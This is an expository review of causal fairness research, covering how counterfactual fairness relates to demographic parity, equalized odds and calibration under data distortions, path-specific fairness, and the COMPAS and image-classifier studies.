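| | Group 1, intact | Group 0, faulty record | Group 0, selection on the outcome | Group 0, selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
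| Share flagged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Outcome among flagged | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Outcome among unflagged | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The court applies the same counterfactually fair rule in each case, but only one criterion still holds under each distortion. Demographic parity holds when the record is faulty, equalized odds when selection is on the outcome, and calibration when selection is on predictors. Anthis and Veitch prove these pairings in Corollary 2.2. They illustrate selection on the outcome with medical data that include only people who had lab work, which is more common among the sick and perhaps among the wealthy. Their example of selection on predictors is a bank that has data only on its own customers, who chose it partly because of their finances and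 their group.

### How the graphs produce the pairings

Let U be unstable housing, Y* the true outcome, Y the recorded outcome, and S whether a person is in the data. The three graphs are:

- Faulty record: U → Y* → Y ← A
- Selection on the outcome: U → Y → S ← A
- Selection on predictors: Y ← U → S ← A

In each graph, A also influences some other feature, such as neighborhood, which a counterfactually fair prediction must ignore.

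When the record is faulty, the collider at Y blocks the path from U to A, so any prediction that uses only housing satisfies demographic parity. Equalized odds and calibration fail for the same reasons as in the lending model. Equalized odds fails because conditioning on Y opens that path, and calibration fails because conditioning on the prediction does not block the arrow from A to Y.

With selection, everyone in the data has the same value of S, which opens the collider at S and makes A statistically dependent on variables it does not influence. If selection depends on the outcome, the path from U to A runs through Y, so conditioning on Y closes it and gives equalized odds. If selection depends on housing, the path from Y to A runs through U, so conditioning on U closes it and gives calibration.

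Theorem 2 of the paper generalizes this reasoning. For demographic parity, no open path may connect A with the features A does not influence. For equalized odds, any open path between A and those features must pass through Y. For calibration, any open path between A and Y must pass through those features. Conditioning must also not open a closed path. A corollary gives similar conditions for seven other criteria, such as equal false positive rates alone.

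The impossibility proofs still apply under the theorem. Suppose a graph meets the conditions for both demographic parity and calibration. An open path between A and Y would have to pass through the features that A does not influence, so part of it would be an open path between A and those features. The condition for demographic parity forbids such a path. Therefore no open path connects A and Y, and base rates are equal.

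A graph may also match none of the criteria. Suppose police record half of group 0's offenses, and the data then omit half of the people in group 0 who have no recorded offense. The court's rule now flags 54% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. The false positive rate is 44% in group 0 and 33% in group 1. Among flagged people, 46% in group 0 and 60% in group 1 have a recorded offense. The rule is still counterfactually fair, but it fails all three criteria.

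### What the theorem assumes

Anthis and Veitch assume that the protected attribute shares no hidden common cause with the features or the outcome. They find this reasonable because the other variables in a model do not usually cause someone's race or sex, although selection can create the same kind of dependence as a common cause.

The paper also assumes that the association between A and Y is "purely spurious". Formally, once we know a person's group, only the features that group does not influence carry information about the outcome. The paper also describes this as A having no effect on Y, but in the graph with a faulty record, A affects the recorded outcome, though not the true one.

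This assumption excludes many ordinary cases. It fails, for example, when a lender's data include applicants' pay, employers pay one group better, and pay affects repayment. Schooling and prior arrests can raise the same problem. Anthis and Veitch acknowledge the limitation and leave such cases to future work.

Finally, they assume faithfulness between A, Y and the features behind the prediction.

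### An experiment with income data

Anthis and Veitch checked the pairings on Adult, a public data set for predicting income. They added a simulated protected attribute with two groups of equal size. In one group, they changed the entry for race to "Other" with probability 0.8, so that the attribute influenced a feature. They created three distorted versions of the data, one for each graph.

On each version, they trained an ordinary model that used the attribute A and all the features. To get a counterfactually fair prediction for a person, they ran this model once with each value of A and averaged the two predictions, weighted by the size of each group. This works if the association is purely spurious, because the ordinary prediction then depends only on A and the features that A does not influence, and averaging removes A. The table gives the gaps between the groups in percentage points.

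| Distortion | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty record | −0.05 | 9.06 | −81.58 |
| Selection on the outcome | 13.21 | −0.21 | 22.25 |
| Selection on predictors | 14.28 | 7.89 | 0.40 |

The gap that matches the distortion is always below half a percentage point, while the other gaps range from 8 to 82 points. Since the researchers built the distortions themselves, the experiment confirms the pairings for data known to have these graphs. An auditor with real data would first have to work out which graph applies.

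When the experiment's data were selected on the outcome, the counterfactually fair prediction was less accurate than the ordinary model on the distorted data (86.1% compared with 87.7%) but more accurate on the undistorted data (86.6% compared with 85.7%). This fits the paper's theorem on accuracy under selection, which for selection on the outcome also requires the overall outcome rate to be the same in both populations. With a faulty record, which the theorem does not cover, the counterfactually fair prediction was 82.0% accurate on the undistorted data, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary model and 86.7% for a model trained on correct data. With selection on predictors, the counterfactually fair prediction and the ordinary model were almost equally accurate.

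Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a similar argument for equalized odds that doesn't rely on counterfactuals. Their example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Pneumonia and the patient's sex both influence the image, and they may be correlated with each other because of where the data come from. A classifier's overall error rate is a weighted average of its error rates for sick women, sick men, healthy women and healthy men. Equalized odds makes the error rate the same for sick women and sick men, and the same for healthy women and healthy men. If the correlation between sex and pneumonia changes but the overall share of sick patients does not, weight shifts only between groups with equal error rates, so the overall error rate stays the same.

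Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate classifier with this stability satisfies equalized odds and that, if it is informative, it fails demographic parity whenever sex and pneumonia are correlated. They tested this by training on X-rays in which 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary neural network did best on data with the same proportions, but its performance fell quickly as the proportions changed. The argument assumes that the disease looks much the same in both groups. Makar and D'Amour note that heart conditions look very different in children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so their description of the best classifier would not apply there.

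### Does counterfactual fairness guarantee the matching criterion?

Anthis and Veitch built on work about text classifiers. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues considered models that should ignore some aspect of a text. For example, a film rating predicted from a review should not change if "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant". They proved that this invariance implies equalized odds if the outcome influences the text. If the text influences the outcome, the invariance implies demographic parity when there is no selection, and equalized odds when there is selection, no common cause and a purely spurious association.

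Veitch and colleagues claimed only that invariance implies the criterion, and warned that the converse does not hold in general. Anthis and Veitch added calibration and, by assuming faithfulness, turned the implications into equivalences. For calibration, however, even showing that invariance implies the criterion requires more than they assume.

A court that gives everyone the same prediction is counterfactually fair. In the example of selection on predictors, 47% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 reoffend, so the prediction is not calibrated. Faithfulness excludes this case if the graph contains an arrow from housing to the prediction, because it then requires the prediction to depend on housing, and a constant is independent of everything.

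Faithfulness does not rule out a more realistic case. Suppose a bank's customers each have a 20%, 60% or 90% chance of repaying, depending only on features that group does not influence. The bank approves those with a 60% or 90% chance. In group 0, half of the approved customers have a 60% chance and half have a 90% chance. In group 1, fewer people with a 60% chance chose this bank, so they make up only 20% of approved customers, and the other 80% have a 90% chance. A score equal to each customer's exact chance of repaying is calibrated. But 75% of approved customers repay in group 0 and 84% in group 1, so the decision is not calibrated, even though it is counterfactually fair.

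Faithfulness rules out independences that do not come from the graph, but the problem here is that an independence stated in the theorem fails to hold. The proof shows that outcome and group are independent among people with the same features, and then replaces the features with the prediction. That replacement is valid if the prediction keeps all the information in the features about the outcome, as an exact probability does. A yes/no decision can combine people with different chances of the outcome, and selection can make the mix differ between groups. In the court example, the decision was calibrated only because housing had just two values.

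Demographic parity and equalized odds do not have this problem. If the features are independent of group, any function of them is too, and the same holds among people with the same outcome.

### Does the matching criterion guarantee counterfactual fairness?

A calibrated score can violate counterfactual fairness. If the bank adds 0.01 to the score of everyone in group 1, no score occurs in both groups, so the weaker form of calibration holds trivially. But every customer would have received a different score in the other group. The faithfulness assumption rules out this score, along with the earlier examples where demographic parity held without counterfactual fairness.

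If we do not assume faithfulness, an independence between group and decision does not show that group has no effect on anyone's decision. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, begin with a two-variable case, which we can take to be group and a yes/no decision. Suppose a lender approves half of each group. Group may make no difference to anyone, or everyone may get the opposite decision in the other group, as with the perverse lender described earlier. Both possibilities, and every mixture of them, fit the same data.

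Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences limits the share of people for whom the attribute makes a difference. The approval rates sometimes limit that share. If the lender approves 90% of each group, at most 10% of applicants could be approved only in group 0 and another 10% only in group 1, so at least 80% would get the same decision in either group.

Fawkes and Evans also prove that, when all variables are discrete, counterfactually fair models have measure zero among the models that satisfy the required independences. A model drawn at random from a continuous distribution over those models would therefore have zero probability of being counterfactually fair. Researchers often defend faithfulness with a similar argument, since violations of it have measure zero among all models with a given graph. Fawkes and Evans point out the similarity, but their result is a reason not to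 infer counterfactual fairness from an independence.

The two arguments start from different sets of models. The argument for faithfulness relies on an exact cancellation being an unlikely coincidence. This is plausible for unadjusted data, but much less so for a model trained to satisfy demographic parity, since such training can produce the cancellation.

Fawkes and Evans show that, for almost all discrete causal models, a counterfactually fair function of the features can use only features that A does not influence. If A influences every feature, only constant predictions are counterfactually fair. These satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds but fail calibration when base rates differ, so we have no useful prediction to match with a criterion using the graph. The result does not cover continuous variables, for which an equation such as X = A + U can allow more counterfactually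 fair functions.

### When the same graph supports two criteria

Plečko and Meinshausen also derive a criterion from a causal graph, but their result still requires a value judgment. They use Kilbertus and colleagues' idea of a resolving variable, a descendant of A that A influences in a way we consider legitimate. Department choice in the Berkeley admissions data might be one, if we think applicants choose freely. The same variable can be resolving for one decision and not for another. An employer hiring for physical work might treat strength as resolving, but the organizers of an athletics program might not, if they don't want strength to give men an advantage.

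Their method converts one group's data to the level of another but leaves resolving variables unchanged. Theorem 3 of their paper gives the resulting criterion for each of four simple cases.

| Graph | Judgment | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| A → X → Y | X is not resolving | Demographic parity |
| A → X → Y | X is resolving | Calibration |
| A → Y → X | Y is not resolving | Demographic parity |
| A → Y → X | Y is resolving | Equalized odds |

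For calibration, they require the score to equal the true probability of the outcome given X, the condition missing from Anthis and Veitch's theorem. They note that calibration is not guaranteed without this condition, because it still depends on how one builds the classifier.

Suppose 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have a degree, and 80% of people with a degree and 40% of people without one repay their loans. If having a degree is resolving, the lender can score people with a degree 0.8 and everyone else 0.4. These scores are calibrated, but their average is higher in group 1. If having a degree is not resolving, the lender treats a third of the people in group 0 without a degree as if they had one. If it then approves everyone who counts as having a degree, it approves 60% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. But 67% of those approved in group 0 repay, compared with 80%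 in group 1, so calibration fails. The graph is the same in both cases, so the choice of criterion depends on whether the lender should answer for differences in education.

Anthis and Veitch don't need to judge which influences of A on the prediction are legitimate, because counterfactual fairness allows none. They also assume a purely spurious association, which excludes the graph A → X → Y, where the question is hardest.

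Treating a variable as resolving can have unintended effects. Plečko and Meinshausen give an example in which group influences both a non-resolving feature that affects the outcome and a resolving feature that does not. Converting the non-resolving feature removes the influence of group from it, but the outcomes in the training data still reflect that influence. A model therefore gives weight to the resolving feature, only because it reveals group, and predicts higher values for the favored group. They propose converting the outcomes as well, so the model no longer predicts the recorded outcome.

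### A test with photographs

Researchers can sometimes approximate a counterfactual. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024), Jung, Yu and colleagues used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in photographs from two face datasets, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators rejected poor edits, leaving 230 images from CelebA and 144 from LFW. Five other annotators judged that the edit had changed apparent sex correctly in at least 96% of the images and preserved hair color and smiling in about 94% or more.

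The classifiers had to detect blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured counterfactual fairness by the share of predictions that changed after the edit. They measured equalized odds on the original test photographs, by the largest gap between the sexes among people with the same true label. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Training method | CelebA, changed predictions | CelebA, equalized odds gap | LFW, changed predictions | LFW, equalized odds gap |
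|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 47.1 | 18.1 | 7.7 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5 | 51.0 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| MFD | 4.6 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.4 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 1.9 |

Counterfactual pairing trains a model to respond the same way to a photograph and its edited version. It made predictions much more stable, but the equalized odds gap grew slightly in both collections. MFD, a method for reducing differences between groups, brought the equalized odds gap on LFW down to about two points, yet 16% of predictions still changed with apparent sex. This could happen if changes in opposite directions largely cancel, and Jung and colleagues take it as a sign that faithfulness fails. On CelebA, however, MFD also cut the share of changed predictions by more than half, so their conclusion that such methods have little effect on counterfactual fairness fits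 LFW better than CelebA.

They attribute the failure of pairing to features correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. The edited photographs keep the same hair length, so a model's predictions can be unchanged by the edit and still depend on hair length. Jung and colleagues prove that the equalized odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier is at most a measure of how strongly its predictions depend on such a feature. The bound therefore allows a large gap when that dependence is strong.

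To check this explanation, they edited the hair length in 160 CelebA photographs. The edits changed 15% of the ordinary model's predictions and 20% of those made by the model trained with counterfactual pairing. Training a model to ignore one shortcut seems to have made it rely more on another. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, trains a model to match the average of an ordinary model's responses to the original and edited photographs. With this method, the hair edits changed only 11% of predictions, and the equalized odds gaps were the smallest in both collections. However, its accuracy on CelebA was 93.1%, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary model.

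The results do not contradict Anthis and Veitch's theorem, because its condition for equalized odds is not met. In Jung and colleagues' graph, sex does not influence the hair-length feature, but an open path connects the two without passing through the label. The practical difficulty is that someone who assumed the graph for selection on the outcome would have expected pairing to reduce the gap.

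Whether sex influences hair length is debatable. Jung and colleagues define sex by visible traits such as facial hair and jawline, which do not cause long hair. If we instead count social conventions about hair as an effect of sex, a proper counterfactual photograph would often change the hair too. A classifier that relies on hair length would then fail counterfactual fairness as well as equalized odds.

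## Does sorting causal paths into fair and unfair remove the conflict?

Plečko and Meinshausen's method leads to demographic parity or calibration, depending on whether we treat a variable such as education as a legitimate influence. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) extends this idea from single variables to causal paths. It concludes that demographic parity and calibration, which it calls statistical and predictive parity, are two ends of a spectrum and "not really mutually exclusive". When base rates differ, however, no point on that spectrum satisfies both. Once someone has judged which influences are fair, a decision-maker can use the sorted paths to work out how far to depart from each criterion.

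### Splitting a gap into three effects

Their graph is the standard fairness model, a simplified template that they introduced in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. It contains the protected attribute A, the outcome Y, the prediction R and two other sets of variables. A may influence the mediators, W, such as education. It does not influence the confounders, Z, such as age, but may share a hidden common cause with them, so A need not be a root of the graph. Both W and Z can affect Y and R. The model rules out any other hidden common causes.

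The gap between two groups then divides into three effects:

- Direct: take the people in group 0 and change their group to 1, but leave their mediators as they are. The effect is the change in their rate of positive predictions.
- Indirect: take the same people with their group set to 1, and change their mediators from the values they would have in group 1 to those they have in group 0.
- Spurious: set everyone's group to 1, and subtract the rate among people who really belong to group 1 from the rate among those who belong to group 0. Any difference comes from the confounders.

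Since the indirect and spurious effects run from group 1 to group 0, they enter with a minus sign:

gap = direct − indirect − spurious.

The same split works for the outcome. Suppose the chance of repaying a loan is 0.2 + 0.1A + 0.4W + 0.2Z, where A is the group (0 or 1), W is 1 for people with a degree and Z is 1 for people over 40. Belonging to group 1 raises the share with a degree from 40% to 60%. Group 1 also happens to be older, with 50% over 40 compared with 30% in group 0. The base rates are 42% in group 0 and 64% in group 1. Of the 22-point gap, 10 points are direct, 8 come from degrees (an indirect effect of −8) and 4 come from age (a spurious effect of −4).

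Plečko and Bareinboim prove that ordinary data determine all three effects if the standard fairness model is correct. To estimate the direct effect, for example, one compares people from the two groups who have the same values of the mediators and confounders, and averages the differences over the combinations found in group 0.

### The rule for allowed and forbidden effects

The sorting follows American discrimination law. Plečko and Bareinboim associate the direct effect with disparate treatment, the doctrine that prohibits using the protected attribute in a decision. They associate indirect effects with disparate impact, which concerns practices that look neutral but harm a protected group. A company can defend such a practice as a business necessity, so some variables may be legitimate even though they differ between groups.

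Their rule applies this to each effect separately. An effect must be zero in the prediction unless business necessity covers it, in which case it must be as large as in the real outcome. Earlier work on path-specific fairness imposed the first requirement but let allowed effects take any size. Plečko and Bareinboim call the second requirement causal predictive parity. In the loan example, if a court allowed only the effect of education, the predicted gap would have to be exactly 8 points.

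If the court allows none of the three effects, each must be zero, so the gap is zero. For a yes/no prediction, a zero gap is demographic parity. But the gap can also be zero when the effects are not, because a direct effect of 5 points can cancel an opposite indirect effect of the same size.

If the court allows every path, the predicted gap must equal the gap in base rates. A score that gives each person's exact chance of the outcome, given A, W and Z, meets this requirement. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Mind the Gap* that such a score has the same three effects as the outcome, and it is also calibrated.

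But the rule alone does not guarantee calibration. Suppose 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 repay, and the gap is entirely a direct effect of group membership. A lender approves 20% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 by lottery. The direct effect is 20 percentage points for both approval and repayment, and the other effects are zero, so the lender satisfies the rule when all causal paths are allowed. But because approval is random, 40% of approved applicants repay in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Matching average effects leads to calibration only if the prediction is also accurate.

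### Why calibration carries the effect of group

Theorem 1 of the paper explains what calibration has to do with causal effects. Write Y₀ and Y₁ for the outcomes a person would have in group 0 and group 1, and R₀ and R₁ for the predictions they would receive. The calibration gap at a prediction r is then the sum of two terms:

P(Y=1 | A=1, R=r) − P(Y=1 | A=0, R=r)
= [P(Y₁=1 | A=1, R=r) − P(Y₀=1 | A=1, R=r)]
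+ [P(Y₀=1 | R₁=r) − P(Y₀=1 | R₀=r)].

The first bracket is the effect of group on the outcome, averaged over the members of group 1 who received r. The second bracket holds everyone's group at 0 for the outcome. It compares people who would receive r as members of group 1 with people who would receive r as members of group 0. Calibration requires the two brackets to cancel.

The proof adds and subtracts intermediate quantities, which leaves one further difference:

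P(Y₀=1 | A=1, R₀=r) − P(Y₀=1 | A=0, R₀=r).

This is zero if A is a root, because both groups then have the same distribution of background factors. It can be nonzero if there is a confounder such as age. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore prove the theorem only for the graph without confounders. They say the argument is essentially the same with confounders, but they do not prove it. Their own analysis of COMPAS includes two confounders.

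A linear example shows the cancellation. An employer predicts how many sales a worker will make each week. Members of group 1 get two more years of training, each year adds two sales, and customers' prejudice gives group 1 another two. With U for the background factors that influence training,

W = 2A + U and Y = 2A + 2W + noise.

The most accurate score is R = 2A + 2W. A member of group 1 with five years of training scores 12. In group 0, this worker would have had three years of training and made 6 sales on average, so the first bracket is 12 − 6 = 6. A member of group 0 needs six years of training to score 12 and makes 12 sales on average, so the second bracket is 6 − 12 = −6. The two brackets sum to zero, so the score is calibrated.

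In general, the first bracket equals the direct coefficient plus the product of the coefficients along the indirect path, here 2 + 2 × 2. The full version of *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) also reports a nonlinear simulation, in which both terms were clearly nonzero and canceled more closely as the sample grew.

### Moving along the spectrum

The same model shows what happens when an employer forbids some of the paths. The parity gap in the table is the difference between the groups' average scores. The calibration gap is the difference in average sales between members of the two groups who have the same score.

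| Allowed paths | Score | Parity gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2U | 0 | 6 |
| Direct only | 2A + 2U | 2 | 4 |
| Through training only | 2W | 4 | 2 |
| Both | 2A + 2W | 6 | 0 |

The two gaps add up to 6 in every row, the total effect of group on sales. Allowing a path moves its share of that effect from one column to the other. In the two middle rows, the score satisfies neither criterion. Hamman and Dutta found the same kind of lower bound using mutual information.

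Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis does not include equalized odds, and sorting paths into fair and unfair does not determine which score satisfies it. Suppose U and the noise follow normal distributions. If 2U has twice the variance of the noise, the score that allows only training satisfies equalized odds exactly. If 2U and the noise have equal variance, equalized odds requires a parity gap of 3, which matches no row of the table. The required gap therefore depends on how much luck there is in sales, which has no bearing on whether it is fair to reward training.

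### The COMPAS analysis

Plečko and Bareinboim applied their rule to the Broward County data, comparing white defendants (group 0) with all non-white defendants (group 1). They treated sex and age as confounders, and juvenile offenses, prior offenses and the degree of the charge as mediators. They imagined a court that allows differences due to sex and age but forbids the direct and indirect effects of race. To show that a tool could comply, they built their own prediction with the fairadapt package. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

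| Effect | Actual reoffending | Northpointe's prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.08 ± 2.59 | 6 ± 2.96 | −0.72 ± 1.11 |
| Indirect | −5.06 ± 1.24 | −7.73 ± 1.53 | −0.25 ± 1.98 |
| Spurious | −3.17 ± 1.53 | −3.75 ± 1.58 | −2.75 ± 1.22 |

By the formula above, non-white defendants had a recorded reoffending rate about 8 points higher than white defendants, but Northpointe's predictions differed by about 17 points. The direct effect accounts for 6 of the 9 extra points and the indirect effect for most of the rest.

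Northpointe's prediction violates the hypothetical court's ruling on both the direct and the indirect effect. The adjusted prediction complies with the ruling because its direct and indirect effects are not detectably different from zero, and its spurious effect is statistically compatible with the spurious effect in the outcomes.

The direct effect would be a violation whether or not the court allowed it, because it is close to zero in the outcomes and the rule therefore requires it to be roughly zero in the prediction. This is the most useful result of the analysis, because people who disagree about which paths are fair can still accept it. Whether the indirect effect is a violation depends more on the ruling. If the court allowed it, Northpointe's estimate would exceed the estimate for outcomes by 2.7 points, but the two intervals overlap slightly.

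Plečko and Bareinboim say that the predictions "clearly violate" the doctrine of disparate treatment. This goes further than their evidence, because their model counts an effect of race as direct if it does not pass through the three measures of criminal history. The 6 points therefore include any influence race has through other characteristics the tool considers, such as employment, so they do not show that the tool uses race itself.

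The researchers adjusted the data in four ways, always removing the direct effect but allowing the spurious effect, the indirect effect, both, or neither. Over ten repetitions, allowing neither brought the predictions closest to demographic parity and furthest from calibration. Allowing both had the opposite result and also ranked defendants most accurately. Criminal history made most of the difference, while allowing the effects of age and sex changed little.

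The pattern was similar in census data on the pay of American government employees, where the protected attribute was sex. An ordinary model was close to calibration but far from demographic parity. Removing the direct and indirect effects of sex brought the predictions close to demographic parity but took them far from calibration.

Reconciling the criteria here therefore means that a court first decides which effects to allow, and that decision determines how much of each criterion to give up. This is more informative than simply choosing between two criteria, because it gives a reason for a gap of a particular size. But the criteria still trade off in the experiments, as the impossibility proof implies they must.

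### Who decides what is necessary?

Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and legal requirements to settle which paths business necessity covers. An employer accused of disparate impact must show that its policy is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". But according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), lawyers have long disputed how far this defense reaches. On a broad view, any policy that raises profits is necessary because it helps a firm avoid bankruptcy. On a narrow view, a policy is not necessary if a competitive firm could do without it at modest cost. The broad view would move many predictions toward calibration and the narrow view toward demographic parity.

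The requirement that an allowed effect keep its full size is also questionable. A business necessity defense lets an employer use a variable that creates a gap but doesn't require it to reproduce the whole gap. Even after a successful defense, the plaintiff can propose an alternative that serves the employer's interests with less disparity. European law has a similar concept, objective justification. *FairPFN* (2025) describes it as requiring a proportionality test, under which a justified indirect effect may persist only as far as necessary. A lender who reduced an allowed gap from 8 points to 5 would violate Plečko and Bareinboim's rule. They require the full effect because calibration does, which will not persuade someone who doubts that calibration is the right standard for that path.

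They do not apply this requirement strictly themselves. *Mind the Gap* analyzes Northpointe's score under a different imagined ruling, which allows both indirect and spurious effects. It finds a smaller indirect effect in the score than in the outcomes and sees no concerning violation, although their rule requires the two to be equal. The direct effect of race is still a violation in this analysis.

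### When the rule is hard to satisfy

The rule compares averages, and the full version of the paper shows that some prediction can always satisfy it. A rule that required allowed effects to have the right size for every kind of person would be harder to satisfy. Suppose each year of training adds two sales for workers in group 0 but three for those in group 1. A score that ignores group must rise by the same amount for the same extra year, so it cannot match both effects.

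Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, prove a general version of this. They express effects as derivatives, which suits attributes such as age that take many values. A prediction can have no direct effect of A and also match the effect of an allowed variable W everywhere if and only if A and W do not interact, that is,

∂²E[Y | A, W, Z] / ∂W ∂A = 0.

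They call this a strong assumption and offer a training method that balances the two aims when the assumption fails. In simulations where the effects added up, stronger tuning brought the prediction closer to both aims. Where the effects multiplied, stronger tuning reduced the forbidden effect but did not improve the allowed ones to a similar degree.

Their simulations also show why removing the protected attribute from a model is not enough. In one, the attribute directly lowered the outcome by one unit, and each of two correlated variables raised it by one. When the researchers suppressed only the direct effect, the model reduced the weight of each correlated variable by about half a unit, because these variables, which it was still allowed to use, had taken over part of the attribute's direct effect.

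Turning a score into decisions can also undo the result. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of a company that has hired 49% of women and 51% of men. If each applicant's score is the hiring rate for their sex, the scores reproduce the 2-point gap, which satisfies the rule if the court allows the effect. But a cutoff of 50% rejects every woman and accepts every man, which widens the gap to 100 points. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore distinguish two kinds of permission. Weak business necessity allows the gap inherited from real outcomes but forbids the cutoff from adding to it, while strong business necessity allows both. In the COMPAS data, they found that the cutoff contributed noticeably to all three effects.

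The standard fairness model also treats all mediators as one path, whereas a court might accept some and reject others. *PopResume* (2026), which provides data for auditing AI systems that screen résumés, separates job-relevant qualifications from proxies for group membership. These can influence each other, so the size of each effect depends on which one changes first. The method therefore averages over both orders. Even when the causal graph is known, data do not always determine the effects along selected paths. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) determines them by assuming, as Plečko and Meinshausen do, that people keep their rank when their group changes.

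### Can selective invariance resolve the conflict?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, that causal methods ease conflicts among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and accuracy. In one paragraph, they propose that treating fairness as a property of causal paths softens the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds and allows a "better-informed choice of fairness metric". This too is a way of choosing between the criteria, and the paper does not show that both can hold together.

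Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, calling causality "the Solution" in the subtitle. They describe each goal as a demand for invariance, meaning that a model should behave the same way when something changes. Fairness requires this when the protected attribute changes, and robustness requires it when, for example, a model moves to a new hospital. Accuracy conflicts with these demands because a model can improve it by using any predictive difference. The authors propose selective invariance, which blocks only the paths that people judge unfair or unstable. They mention the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds in their introduction, but analyze other conflicts, such as those between fairness and accuracy and between privacy and usefulness.

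Their main illustration is a simulation of 6,000 patients in three hospitals, in which a model predicts who will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. Age group is the protected attribute. It influences readmission directly, through laboratory results, and through insurance type. The researchers treat the path through laboratory results as legitimate and the other two as unfair. Hospitals also influence readmission through their policies and leave traces in medical images that don't affect readmission.

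Binkyte and colleagues compared five methods:

- an ordinary model that uses age, laboratory results, insurance and image traces;
- the same model with random noise added to every input for privacy;
- a model without age as an input, trained with a penalty for departing from demographic parity;
- a model trained on varied hospitals and on data with altered insurance types;
- a causal model that uses only laboratory results and the hospital.

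The causal model scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The model trained on varied hospitals was best at predicting for a hospital outside its training data. The demographic parity penalty also gave a good fairness score but reduced accuracy, because it weakened the legitimate path along with the unfair ones.

The fairness score measures how much a prediction changes, on average, when one switches a patient's insurance type and keeps the other inputs fixed. This is different from all three criteria. The causal model does not use insurance, so it automatically gets a perfect score. A model that used age itself but ignored insurance would also get one, even though the researchers consider the direct effect of age unfair.

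The graph suggests that the causal model, which performed best on fairness, probably violates all three criteria. Age influences laboratory results, so predictions differ between age groups and demographic parity fails. Among patients with the same prediction, age still affects readmission directly and through insurance, so calibration fails. Equalized odds also fails unless effects happen to cancel, because conditioning on readmission does not block the path from age to laboratory results.

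Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the simulation. It uses a single invented system, the causal model is given that system's graph, and only the causal model receives the hospital as an input. The explainability score measures reliance on the variables that the causal model uses, so that model's perfect score is automatic too.

They also concede that some disagreements about fairness concern values. People may think it wrong to base a decision on a causal relationship even if it is real. In such cases, they write, "causality does not eliminate trade-offs", though it can show where the trade-offs come from. In the simulation, the researchers decided that laboratory results were a legitimate path. Someone who thought that older patients' results reflected years of worse care might forbid that path too, and the graph would not show who was right.

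## Are causal versions of the criteria compatible, and do they test the same thing?

Equalized odds and calibration compare groups that usually differ in more than the protected attribute. Three proposals rewrite the criteria to change what is compared. One compares two treatments of the same population, another compares people whom a decision would affect in the same way, and the third compares similar members of two groups. The rewritten criteria can sometimes be satisfied together when base rates differ, but this leaves the error rates of the actual groups as unequal as before.

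We can compare the proposals using an earlier example. In each of two groups of 1,000 loan applicants, 80% of people with a degree and 40% of people without one would repay. In group 0, 400 applicants have a degree, and in group 1, 600 do. The lender approves everyone with a degree and no one else. This decision is calibrated, but it fails equalized odds because the lender approves 320 of the 560 people in group 0 who would repay (57%) and 480 of the 640 in group 1 (75%). An applicant from group 0 who would repay might complain that the lender rejects people like them more often than in group 1.

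### The same people in two worlds

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, compare a world in which a decision-maker treats everyone as a member of group 0 with one in which the same decision-maker treats everyone as a member of group 1. They take the decision-maker's perception of a person's group as the cause, so everything settled before that perception, such as a degree, is the same in both worlds.

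Let Y₀ and R₀ be a person's outcome and prediction in the first world, and Y₁ and R₁ in the second. Causal equalized odds requires

P(R₀=1 | Y₀=y) = P(R₁=1 | Y₁=y), for y=0 and y=1.

Causal predictive parity requires

P(Y₀=1 | R₀=1) = P(Y₁=1 | R₁=1).

If the lender first learns an applicant's group when the application arrives, perceiving it changes neither the degree nor the repayment, so the two worlds are identical.

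| | Perceived as group 0 | Perceived as group 1 | Actual group 0 | Actual group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Share approved | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Repayment among approved | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both causal criteria hold because each world contains all 2,000 applicants, half of whom have a degree. The ordinary criteria use each group's own share of degrees.

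### Equal outcome rates return as a premise

Rahmattalabi and Xiang conclude that there is "no fundamental disagreement" between causal criteria. Their Theorem 1 states that if causal parity holds, meaning the outcome is equally common in the two worlds, then some classifier satisfies both causal equalized odds and causal predictive parity.

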